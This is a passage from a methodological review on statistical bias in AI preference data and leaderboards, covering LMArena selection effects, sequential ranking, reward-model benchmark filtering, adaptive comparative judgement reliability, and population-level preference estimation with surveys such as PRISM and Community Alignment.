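LMArena estimated a smaller effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, because more votes reduce the effect of chance. It also objected to a simulation by Singh and colleagues that found a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. That result depends on the assumed differences between versions, and if one version really is better, it deserves its higher score. But the provider has still had more attempts than a competitor that submitted one model, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which company would do better with the same number of attempts.

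Inverse-probability weights correct for how the site chose comparisons, so they can't remove the bias that arises when the provider chooses which result to publish after seeing the votes. If the other results are missing from the public data, an outsider may not know how many there were. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions.

The 2026 policy still allows several private versions. It marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the site has collected enough fresh votes. The fresh votes would remove the selection bias only if the score excluded the old votes, and would halve it if the score used equal numbers of both.

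### Looking at the leaderboard more than once

Even with good weights, a 95% interval has its stated error rate only when computed once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. Arena updates its leaderboards often, with changes on 23, 24 and 26 October, for example (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). It also waits for a new model's rating to stabilise before listing it, so the results affect when the rating is first published.

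Checking a ranking repeatedly as data arrive gives its confidence intervals more chances to be wrong. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and computed their possible ranks 200 times along the way. The methods were supposed to produce an error in at most 5% of runs. They did so in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the statistical test, but in less than 4% when the ranks were computed only once. When the models differed, with gaps of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy, the error rates were 4.6% and 11.7%. The simulation used benchmark questions that every model answered, so the exact figures don't apply to votes, but the same problem arises when the top models on a leaderboard are close.

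*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SERPANT, a method for ranking language models from votes. Its guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning the chance of ever making a false claim stays below a chosen limit, no matter how often people check the results or when they stop collecting votes.

The idea can be explained as a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and, in every vote between models A and B, bets a fixed share of the current total on A at even odds. If A is no better than B, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore good evidence that A is better.

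With ten models, 90 claims that one model is better than another are possible. As Khosravi and Huo explain, Gu and colleagues divide the permitted error equally among such claims, which raises the threshold in this example from $20 to $1,800. If A wins 60% of the votes, a bettor who stakes a fifth of the money each time would typically reach $1,800 after about 370 votes. If A wins only 52%, it would take about 9,400 votes, even with the best stake. With 100 models, the threshold is $198,000, but because winnings compound, the votes needed rise only to about 610 and 15,200.

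The bettor places each stake before seeing the vote, so the site can choose pairs adaptively without making the bet unfair. Gu and colleagues do this in a tournament, choosing comparisons based on earlier results. A betting test on the direct votes between two models doesn't need the selection probabilities, but it shows only which of the two is better, while the weighted scores rank all the models. In the A–B–C example, the test would eventually show that B is better than A, even though the equally weighted Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first.

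LMArena's published ranking method computes each model's best and worst ranks from ordinary confidence intervals and describes no correction for checking the results repeatedly. Someone who checks the leaderboard every day until a favourite model is clearly ahead should therefore treat the stated confidence level as too high.

### What outsiders can reproduce

Arena says that anyone can audit its leaderboard using the data it has released. An outsider can at least check the calculation that turns votes into scores. LMArena's example code for Arena-Rank downloads a public file of about 140,000 votes and uses only the columns for the first model, the second model and the winner. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model and computes 95% confidence intervals.

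The top models scored close together in the sample results in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. OpenAI's o3 scored 1079.4, with an interval from 1072.9 to 1085.9, and ChatGPT-4o scored 1078.1. The interval for o3 overlapped those of the next five models in the table, so an outsider who gets a slightly different order among these models has not necessarily found a mistake.

Selection is harder to audit. Singh and colleagues' inventory of Arena data lists dates, language tags and topic categories for the older public files. One file has about 100,000 votes with prompts, and another has about 1.9 million without. Neither the inventory nor LMArena's example code mentions selection probabilities.

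Replaying the selection rule is not a realistic alternative. The 2024 formula depends on how many votes each pair had at the time, so a replay would need every earlier vote in order, but Arena releases only a fraction of its data. Singh and colleagues also concluded that Arena did not appear to follow that formula. The 2026 policy can't be replayed without the sizes of its adjustments.

A reuser can instead estimate the probabilities from the dated files. Counting each pair separately gives noisy results, because a pair that made up 0.2% of a month's 5,000 votes would appear only about ten times. Arena's recent policies describe selection by model, which allows a simpler estimate. The reuser can calculate each model's share of the month's votes, multiply the shares of a pair's two models, and divide by the sum of these products over all the pairs that could have met that month. Comparing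 the predicted and actual counts for the most common pairs would test this estimate. It also assumes that the released votes are a representative sample of the month's votes, which a reuser can't confirm from the public files.

Refitting with these weights is worthwhile even if they are rough, but a change of leader is a poor test of whether they matter. In a public Arena file with about 57,000 votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing five carefully chosen votes, or reversing three, was enough to change the leader. Requiring the confidence intervals to separate as well took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. A better test is to compare the ranges of possible ranks with and without weights, looking most closely at models that retired early or received few votes.

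## Testing reward models and reliability on selected comparisons

Researchers usually rank reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. When the test set comes from an adaptively collected dataset, accuracy depends on which comparisons the collection rule selected.

### How the mix of pairs changes accuracy

Suppose a test set contains clear pairs, where one response is plainly better, and close pairs.

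| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear pairs | 90% | 82% |
| Accuracy on close pairs | 60% | 68% |
| Test set with 70% clear pairs | 81% | 77.8% |
| Test set with 20% clear pairs | 66% | 70.8% |

If 70% of random pairs are clear but only 20% of the pairs selected by entropy sampling are, model 1 scores higher on the random test set and model 2 scores higher on the selected one. The two models tie at 75% accuracy when half the pairs are clear.

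This can be corrected by scoring clear and close pairs separately, then averaging the two accuracies, weighted by the share of each kind of pair in the target. Those shares depend on how the reward model will be used. If it must pick the best of several strong responses, most of the pairs it compares will be close, and model 2 may be the better choice.

Changing the mix of prompts also reverses a ranking in a real benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in six domains and weights the six scores equally, although the domains range from 102 to 495 prompts. By that average, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (78.4%). If every prompt counted equally, the Skywork model would lead by 84.4% to 80.4%, mainly because it does much better in the largest domain, which tests whether responses stay on topic. Neither weighting is likely to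 match the mix of prompts in a particular application.

Filtering can also make a test set too easy. In the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues kept a response only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, which probably removed many borderline cases.

### Test sets chosen against a model

The comparison is even less fair if the rule selected pairs because one model was unsure of them. Suppose three reward models are each confident about 60% of pairs, where they are right 90% of the time, and unsure about the other 40%, where they are right 65% of the time. Each model's overall accuracy is 80%. If a rule selects only pairs that the first model is unsure about, that model scores 65% on them. The second model's uncertainty is unrelated to the first's, so it still scores 80%. The third is built on the same language model as the first and is unsure about 80% of the selected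 pairs, so it scores 70%.

Separating clear pairs from close ones would not fix this, because the selected pairs are hard for one model in particular. In practice some pairs are hard for every model, which would lower all three scores and narrow the gap.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect before reward-model benchmarks existed. It filtered the test sets of four language tasks with each of 18 models in turn. The filter trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of random subsets of the examples, removed the examples that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process.

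Filtering made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. But the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, every model dropped several places when it and the filter were built on the same pretrained model. The researchers had trained the filters and the tested models separately, so sharing a pretrained model was enough to cause the drop.

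Some of the reshuffling was probably noise, because small differences change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But noise would not consistently push models down on their own filtered sets. Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left more examples on which annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended on the most contentious labels. Adaptive preference data can have the same problem, since near-ties are also the pairs on which people disagree most.

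Recent benchmarks for reward models that handle images use similar filters. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) selects pairs that several small models get wrong, on the hypothesis that shared failures come from fundamental limitations rather than one model's quirks. It supports this by showing that the selected pairs are also hard for the best models. *VLRMBench* (2025) keeps only questions that a filtering model got wrong. Neither result shows whether the filtering models and their relatives are ranked fairly, because a pair can be hard for every model and still harder for the model used to select it.

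*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin et al., 2025) provides some evidence that using a model to select comparisons can bias that model's score on them. The benchmark covers agents that browse websites, plan trips and act in simulated homes. Three small models judged ten candidate pairs per task, and the researchers kept pairs of medium or high difficulty. On planning tasks, these three models later scored 31.8%, 45.3% and 45.7%, while three other small models scored 47.8%, 50.6% and 51.8%. Guessing should give about 50% however hard the pairs are, so the lower scores suggest that the filter kept pairs the first three models happened to get wrong.

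This is only a hint, because the sampling error on each score is about 2 percentage points and only the lowest score is clearly below those of the other small models. The pattern is also absent from the perception tasks, where the filter with the lowest planning score scored highest of the six. Men and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They report that the benchmark's scores correlate at 0.98 with success on web tasks, but they calculated this from five reward models, none of which had been used as a filter. A direct test would be to rebuild the benchmark with different filters and compare the rankings, as Phang and colleagues did.

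Until someone runs that test, anyone who holds out part of an adaptive dataset should find out which model guided the selection. That model and others built on the same language model are likely to score too low relative to other models.

### Active testing

A tester can choose informative comparisons without this unfairness by selecting them at random with known probabilities and weighting the results. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed such a method in *Active Testing* (2021).

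Suppose a reward model's losses on four test pairs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.25. A rule picks one pair with probability proportional to its loss, so the probabilities are also 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The expected loss of the selected pair is 0.42, far above the average. But if we divide the selected loss by four times its selection probability, every pair gives exactly 0.25, so a single label would be enough to find the average.

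Nobody knows the losses in advance, so a second model, the surrogate, predicts them. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but it is unbiased even when they are poor, because the weights use the actual selection probabilities. Kossen and colleagues use the weights from Farquhar and colleagues and set a minimum selection probability. In their image-recognition experiments, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on the easier datasets and about half as many on a harder one.

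Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate, since it can't reveal mistakes it makes confidently. On one image dataset, doing so worked worse than random testing, and the best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model. Rules for selecting training data can also be poor for selecting test data. BALD skips pairs to which all its models assign even odds, but those pairs still contribute to the average loss. In their experiment, a BALD-style rule did worse than entropy sampling.

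*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) applied the method to text classification and typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. One combination failed on a dataset of film reviews because of bad labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and the selection rule kept selecting such cases. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem, but in preference data the same fix could discard real disagreement.

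The weights can also cause problems. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their answers in full. Two versions of the weighted method failed to beat random testing on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model, so those questions had low selection probabilities and large weights.

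Liu and colleagues instead use stratified sampling. They have a small surrogate model answer every question ten times, then sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. They sample at random within each group, taking somewhat more questions from the uncertain groups. Their formula keeps the sampling rate in any group below about 1.7 times the rate in any other, apart from rounding, so the weights stay small. On average, the method matched the precision of random testing with 22.9% fewer labels.

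We expect savings of about this size for a reward model's accuracy. In the opening example, 70% of pairs are clear, so random testing would put an average of 30 out of 100 labels on close pairs. For model 1, the best allocation puts 41 there. Weighting the two groups back to their original shares then gives an estimate with 17% less variance than random testing. The saving is modest because we know the model is more likely to get close pairs wrong, but not which ones.

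Others can reuse an actively selected test set to test a different reward model if the publisher recorded the selection probabilities. The weights don't depend on which model is being tested, so they remove the bias for any model that has not trained on the test items. However, the estimate may be much less precise for a model whose mistakes differ from those the surrogate predicted.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

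People who rank items by Bradley–Terry scores also want to know how much of the spread in those scores reflects real differences between the items. Education researchers have argued about this for a decade, because exam boards and schools use comparative judgement to mark students' work. Teachers repeatedly decide which of two essays or portfolios is better, and software fits a Bradley–Terry model to their decisions. Adaptive comparative judgement picks pairs that look similar in quality.

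Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial of the method by the research project that developed it, in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round and by number of wins in the next three, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it tried to pair portfolios with estimated scores about 0.67 apart, so that one had 2-to-1 odds of winning.

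The trial reported a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.95. SSR estimates the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences in quality:

SSR = 1 − (typical standard error of a score)² / (standard deviation of the scores)²

In this trial the standard deviation was 4.45 times the standard error, and 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data, when the true value is zero. Data would be random in this way if, for example, 100 essays were equally good and every comparison were a coin toss.

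1. Random pairing in the first round produces 50 winners and 50 losers. So far, winners have won every comparison between the two groups.
2. The software gives the winners higher scores. From then on it mostly pairs winners with winners and losers with losers.
3. Comparisons within a group provide no evidence about the gap between the groups, so the luck of the first round goes largely uncorrected.
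4. Each later round splits the groups again in the same way, and the scores spread further apart.
5. The standard errors stay small, because the Bradley–Terry model treats comparisons between items with similar scores as highly informative. The SSR therefore rises.

With random pairing, an essay that won in the first round would face first-round losers about 5.5 times in ten rounds and win about 59% of those comparisons. If we treat each group as a single item, the estimated gap is 0.37. If only a tenth of the later comparisons are between the groups, the first-round winners win 76% of their comparisons with the losers, counting the first round, and the estimated gap is 1.17. The true gap is zero in both cases.

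Hamilton and Tawn show in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) that the likelihood argument for ignoring the selection rule still applies. However, adaptive pairing makes sets of judgments with exaggerated scores more likely.

### Tests on real essays

Critics objected that the simulations were unrealistic, so *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) compared adaptive and random pairing on real school essays. A panel of examiners judged 150 English essays in adaptively chosen pairs, and a different panel judged the same essays in random pairs, with 13 or 14 judgments per essay in each case. The first panel also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pairing, which showed how much adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread of the scores.

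The software reported an SSR of 0.97 for the adaptive scores. Correcting for the stretching reduced it to 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the random pairs. In the final analysis, the corrected adaptive SSR was 0.84 and the random-pair SSR was 0.72. Adaptive pairing may therefore have improved reliability, though by much less than the software reported, and the different panels could account for some of the difference between adaptive and random pairs. The scores from random pairs agreed slightly better with examiners' ordinary marks.

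The spread of the scores shows the distortion more directly. Hamilton and Tawn report a standard deviation of 4.65 for the adaptive scores, 1.77 for the random ones, and 1.52 for scores from all the judgments combined.

Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, found a similar problem in essays for the International Baccalaureate. Two teams judged the same essays and each reached an SSR of 0.95, but Kimbell reports that their rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 95% of the variance in each set of scores had reflected the same real differences, the correlation should have been about 0.95. Adaptive pairing need not explain the whole shortfall, because the teams may also have valued different things.

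The company's remedy was to make the pairing less adaptive. It recommended keeping paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart on the score scale, and not trusting the SSR until after 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds for a gap of 2.5. Wider gaps make each comparison less informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with a gap of 0.67 provides about 90% as much information as an evenly matched pair, compared with 60% for a gap of 1.5 and 28% for a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds should remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

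### Correcting the scores afterwards

Hamilton and Tawn tried to keep the efficient pairing and fix the estimates instead. Software commonly adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry fit, because an essay that wins all its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score. The most widely used penalty moves each essay's total wins towards half its comparisons. This works for random pairs, but adaptive pairing already keeps most essays' win rates near half, so the penalty has little effect.

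Another penalty, the α-adjustment, adds a tiny fraction of a win and a loss between every pair of essays. This partly replaces the missing comparisons between the top and bottom essays. In simulations of 100 items over 20 rounds, all four penalties worked well with random pairs, but only the α-adjustment gave roughly the right spread with Swiss pairing. On Vitello and Bramley's adaptive data, the common penalty left a standard deviation of 3.76, while the α-adjustment reduced it to 1.91, or 1.43 with a stronger setting. The stronger setting shrank the scores from random pairs too much, so no single value suits every dataset.

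A bootstrap correction did better in the simulations. It fits the scores, then simulates the whole adaptive process many times as if those scores were true. If an essay's score is 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.8, the process seems to exaggerate the score by 0.8, so the corrected score is 2.2. This removed nearly all the bias, whichever penalty the first fit used. The correction requires the exact pairing algorithm, and Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the real essays because the algorithm's full specification was unavailable.

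### Reliability of AI preference data

The same stretching can occur in AI preference data when a rule pairs items with similar estimated scores and each item gets only a few comparisons. For example, a ranking of responses based on MaxMinLCB data, with a dozen judgments per response, would be at risk. Arena's established models have far more votes, so early luck matters much less. DRTS and DeltaUCB should not cause this particular problem, because they keep comparing apparently strong responses with apparently weak ones. The bootstrap correction is a good option for anyone who has the selection code.

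Reward models are less exposed to selection bias because they score responses by features that many responses share, so one lucky win has little influence. ActiveUltraFeedback has only one comparison per prompt, so it can't provide a reliability statistic for single responses. The 12- and 15-round rules don't carry over because they come from simulations of 100 items with particular spreads of quality. Examiners share a marking standard, but the public may disagree about which chatbot answers are better, and SSR doesn't distinguish that disagreement from carelessness.

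A rule that selects near-ties can make the scores look more reliable while lowering agreement between annotators, the statistic that AI researchers more often report. Suppose each annotator picks the more popular response 90% of the time on clear pairs and 70% of the time on close ones. Two annotators then agree on 82% of clear pairs and 58% of close ones. The same annotators would therefore show 75% overall agreement in a dataset with 70% clear pairs, but 63% in one with 20% clear pairs.

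Agreement rates are easier to compare across datasets if publishers report them separately for close and clear pairs. The best way to check the reliability of scores is to have two separate groups of annotators judge the same items and correlate the results, as in the International Baccalaureate study. Splitting one adaptive dataset in half is a poor substitute, because the same early judgments influenced the choice of pairs in both halves.

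## Estimating what a population prefers

Two groups of annotators can agree closely and still both differ from the public, for example because both came from the same crowdwork site. Estimating what a population prefers therefore requires not only reliable judgments but also a defined population, a defined set of questions, and a method for generalizing from the data to both.

Halpern and colleagues define a population's preference between two responses to a prompt as the chance that a randomly drawn member prefers the first. Estimating it requires a defined population, such as all adults in one country or everyone who uses a chatbot at work. It also requires a set of prompts and responses, with a weight for each, and either a record of each person's selection probability or a model of who took part. Halpern and colleagues also point out that conclusions have to generalise to new responses,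 new prompts and new people. A random sample of people helps only with the last.

### Restoring a group's share

Suppose that everyone prefers either concise or detailed answers. In one group, which makes up 20% of the population, 80% of people prefer concise answers. Among everyone else, 40% do. The population figure is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

so a narrow majority prefers detail. Now suppose an adaptive rule collects 1,000 judgments from 1,000 people and draws half of them from the smaller group, as a rule that looks for disagreement might. The raw data would show 60% in favour of concise answers, which gets the majority wrong.

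To correct this, we can weight each judgment by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. The weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the smaller group and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for everyone else, and the weighted figure is 48%. By Kish's formula, the 1,000 weighted judgments are about as precise as 735 unweighted ones. The standard error rises only from about 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, while the weighting removes an error of 12 points.

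The weights work because the rule chose people at random within each group. Suppose the rule also made people who disagree with most of their own group twice as likely to be chosen as the group's other members.

| People who prefer concise answers | Smaller group | Everyone else | Weighted to population shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the population | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| In the data, if the rule favours unusual members | 67% | 57% | 59% |

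The raw figure is now 62%, and weighting lowers it only to 59%. A demographic check would not reveal a problem, because the weighted groups match the population exactly.

Inverse-probability weights would recover the 48% if the publisher had logged each person's selection probability. Demographic weights can't recover it because the data don't record who is unusual.

### Post-stratification and multilevel regression

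The group weights above are a simple case of post-stratification. The analyst divides the population into cells, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a degree, and computes

estimate = sum over cells of (cell's share of the population) × (average judgment in the cell)

This assumes that the population shares are known, that the data and the census define the cells in the same way, and that every cell contains someone. It also assumes that within a cell, people's chance of being in the data is unrelated to what they prefer. The rule that favoured unusual members broke this last assumption, which we can't test using the judgments alone.

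Finer cells make the last assumption more plausible, but each cell then contains fewer people. Two genders, six age groups, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and 50 states make 12,000 cells, so a dataset of 1,500 people would leave most of them empty.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) uses a model to estimate preferences in cells with little or no data. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts judgments from people's characteristics and treats the effects of, say, the 50 states as draws from one distribution. This pulls the estimate for a state with little data towards the estimates for the others. The analyst then averages the model's predictions for all cells, including the empty ones, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

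In the simplest version, the weight that a cell's own data receive is

n / (n + σ²/τ²)

where n is the number of judgments in the cell, σ² is the variance of a single judgment and τ² is the variance of true preferences across similar cells. If σ² is 0.25 and preferences typically vary by 10 percentage points between cells, σ²/τ² is 25. Four judgments then get a weight of 14%, and 400 get 94%. If all four people in a cell prefer concise answers and similar cells average 45%, the cell's estimate is 53% and not 100%.

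MRP does not need someone in every cell, but it assumes that the regression describes the empty cells correctly. It still requires the people in the data to resemble the other members of their cells. When the rule favours unusual members of a cell, MRP would give about the same wrong answer as ordinary weights, 59%.

### How a tiny correlation causes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error that remains when the people in a dataset differ from everyone else. For an unweighted average,

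error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers across the population and reflects how hard the problem is. It is zero if everyone agrees, and at most 0.5 for a question with two possible answers.

The middle factor depends on the quantity of data through f, the share of the population in the dataset. It is zero if the dataset includes everyone, about 10 if it includes 1% of people, and about 32 if it includes 0.1%.

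The first factor, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures the quality of the data. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the dataset and giving a particular answer. It is positive if people who prefer concise answers are more likely to be included, and zero if inclusion is unrelated to preference.

The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the data was collected, provided the recorded answers are correct. In the first example, the raw figure was 60% and the true figure was 48%. If the population is a million people, the middle factor is 31.6 and σ is 0.5, so ρ must be about 0.008. Even a correlation this small makes the 1,000 judgments only about as accurate as a random sample of 17 people.

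Random sampling keeps ρ to around 1/√N in a population of N people, which cancels out the effect of the population's size. Other ways of collecting data have no such safeguard. If ρ stays the same as the population grows, the error grows in proportion to √N when measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size. The effective sample size is roughly

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.05, data from half the population would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would also be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual confidence interval would be extremely narrow and almost certain to miss the true value.

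A dataset can't reveal its own ρ, because it contains nobody who was left out. Meng suggests borrowing plausible values from similar studies in which the truth later became known. A reuser of preference data may find it easier to think about how much more likely one side was to take part. If people who prefer concise answers were r times as likely to be in the data, and a share s of the data prefers them, the true share is

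s / (s + r × (1 − s))

An observed 60% would mean a true share of 50% if r is 1.5, and 69% if r is 1/1.5. If someone reusing the data can't rule out an r slightly above 1.5, the data don't establish which kind of answer most people prefer.

### Large surveys that missed official figures

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are a good test because official records show roughly how many people were vaccinated. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses, overestimated it by 14 points. A panel of about 1,000 people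 was more accurate than either.

A random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. With roughly 255 million adults in the United States, a 17-point error implies a ρ of only about 0.01. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Errors in the official count can't explain the surveys' overestimates. According to Bradley's summary in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), the two surveys would still have been at least 14 and 11 points too high if the CDC's figures were 5% off.

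The Household Pulse estimate was still 14 points off after weighting matched the sample to the population on education and race. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) notes that neither large survey asked about partisanship or adjusted for the balance of urban and rural residents. Either factor could have made respondents differ from other people of the same education and race, as in the example where weighting only lowered the estimate from 62% to 59%.

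Other countries had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. The error was statistically significant in 29 surveys, and 24 of those overestimated vaccination. But seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated it, so a correction based on them would have made most of the later estimates worse. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with a typical sample of 25,000, compared with 14% in one with 2,700.

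Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), members of the Carnegie Mellon group behind the Facebook survey, defended it in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier version of Bradley and colleagues' paper. They would judge a survey by its intended uses and all its sources of error. They argue that this one performed well for its intended goals, and object that Meng's framework applies only to estimates of a population average and ignores measurement error.

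A constant bias cancels out when someone compares one week with the next, so a survey can track changes well while getting the level wrong. This doesn't help someone reusing the data to estimate what share of a population holds a preference. If annotators tend to pick whichever response they read first, the formula would also wrongly attribute the resulting error to who took part.

Preference datasets also lack an official figure to check against, so if one overstated the public's preference for concise answers by 17 points, probably nobody would notice.

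### Volunteers on comparison sites

Visitors to a site like Arena decide whether to vote, what to ask and how often to come back. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the contributors to such datasets as narrow communities whose prompts lean towards coding and other tasks. The Chatbot Arena data also lack voters' demographics, so researchers who reuse the data can't post-stratify it.

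Even a huge number of votes would not compensate for this. Suppose a million of the world's billion chatbot users each vote once on the same two models, and voting has a correlation of 0.005 with preferring the first, the same size as the correlation Meng found for Trump supporters. The win rate would be off by 8 percentage points, and the million votes would be about as accurate as 40 votes from randomly chosen users. Arena's weights correct only for which models the site showed, so they don't remove the bias from who came to vote.

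Kirk and colleagues ranked models by the same method on Chatbot Arena votes and on their own dataset, PRISM. The GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. The two datasets differ in their participants, prompts and incentives, and Kirk and colleagues also told the models in PRISM to keep their answers to 50 words, so we can't attribute the difference in rankings to Arena's volunteers alone. Arena votes can support a claim about which models the site's visitors prefer on the prompts they bring, but extending that claim to the public would require evidence from outside the site.

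### PRISM and its census-matched samples

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. Participants described their background and values in a survey, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations in total with language models. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. After each opening prompt, participants rated responses from up to four of 21 models on a sliding scale.

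The rest of each conversation was adaptive because the highest-rated model continued it, and participants then rated pairs of responses from that model alone. Pooling all the turns would give extra weight to models that each person already liked, so the opening turns are better for comparing models.

PRISM as a whole is not a representative sample of the world's population. Its participants were born in 75 countries, but 42% came from the United States or the United Kingdom, 65% were White and 59% had a degree. None lived in India or China, and all had to be fluent in English.

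For the US and the UK, Kirk and colleagues aimed for samples of at least 300 people that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They then removed participants with missing details or an uneven mix of conversations and rebalanced the rest, which left 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. Some groups still differed from the census by about 7 percentage points. The UK sample had too few people over 65, and the US sample had too many White people. Exact matching is impossible at this size because some targets aren't whole numbers, such as the target of 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24 in one of the samples.

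Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of more than 6 percentage points, so the matched samples can support only rough claims about British and American adults, and only if crowdworkers resemble other people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues warn that crowdworkers tend to be younger, better educated and more digitally active. They also note that dropping people to match the census shrinks the sample, which makes it less representative in unmeasured ways.

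The ranking of models changed with the participants, though chance could explain much of the change. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa, but only 60 participants came from Asia and 118 from Africa. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 people at random, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were almost level.

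An average can also hide that a model serves some groups worse. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people from the US sample choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were White, the chosen model tended to suit the whole sample slightly better than one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-White participants worse. No model was popular enough to avoid this problem, as even the best had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it was among the opening responses.

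A sample can change when only some participants return for a follow-up study. *PRISM-X* (2026) includes 530 of the original 1,500 participants. The share aged 18 to 24 fell from 20% to 15%, while the share aged 55 to 64 rose from 13% to 18%. Post-stratification can correct for age, but not for whatever else made people more likely to return.

### Community Alignment and its annotators

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) presents Community Alignment, a much larger dataset from Meta. It contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the choices involve languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so anyone reusing the data can directly measure disagreement on a single prompt.

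The target population was each country's users of generative AI, rather than all its adults. A vendor tried to recruit annotators who matched these users in age, gender, education and ethnicity, using national figures for ethnicity where data on users did not exist, but had trouble doing so. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave to recruit missing groups and then selected balanced subsets totalling 2,215 people, including 350 in the US and 775 in India. These subsets are within 5 percentage points of their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, whose shares are up to 10 points off.

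Balancing did not correct the skew in education. About 77% of the US annotators had at least a post-secondary qualification, both before and after balancing. A reuser could post-stratify on education, but only about 33 of the 350 people in the balanced US subset had no more than secondary schooling, so they would get large weights. All annotators also needed some English to follow the instructions. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subsets as fully representative. The subsets support claims about AI users in these countries who know some English, as long as preferences don't depend much on education.

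Any population estimate is also less precise than the number of choices suggests. A random sample of 233,319 people would have a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, but the median annotator made 67 choices, and one person's choices reflect the same tastes. If each annotator always preferred the same kind of answer, the balanced US subset would be no more precise than 350 independent judgments, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

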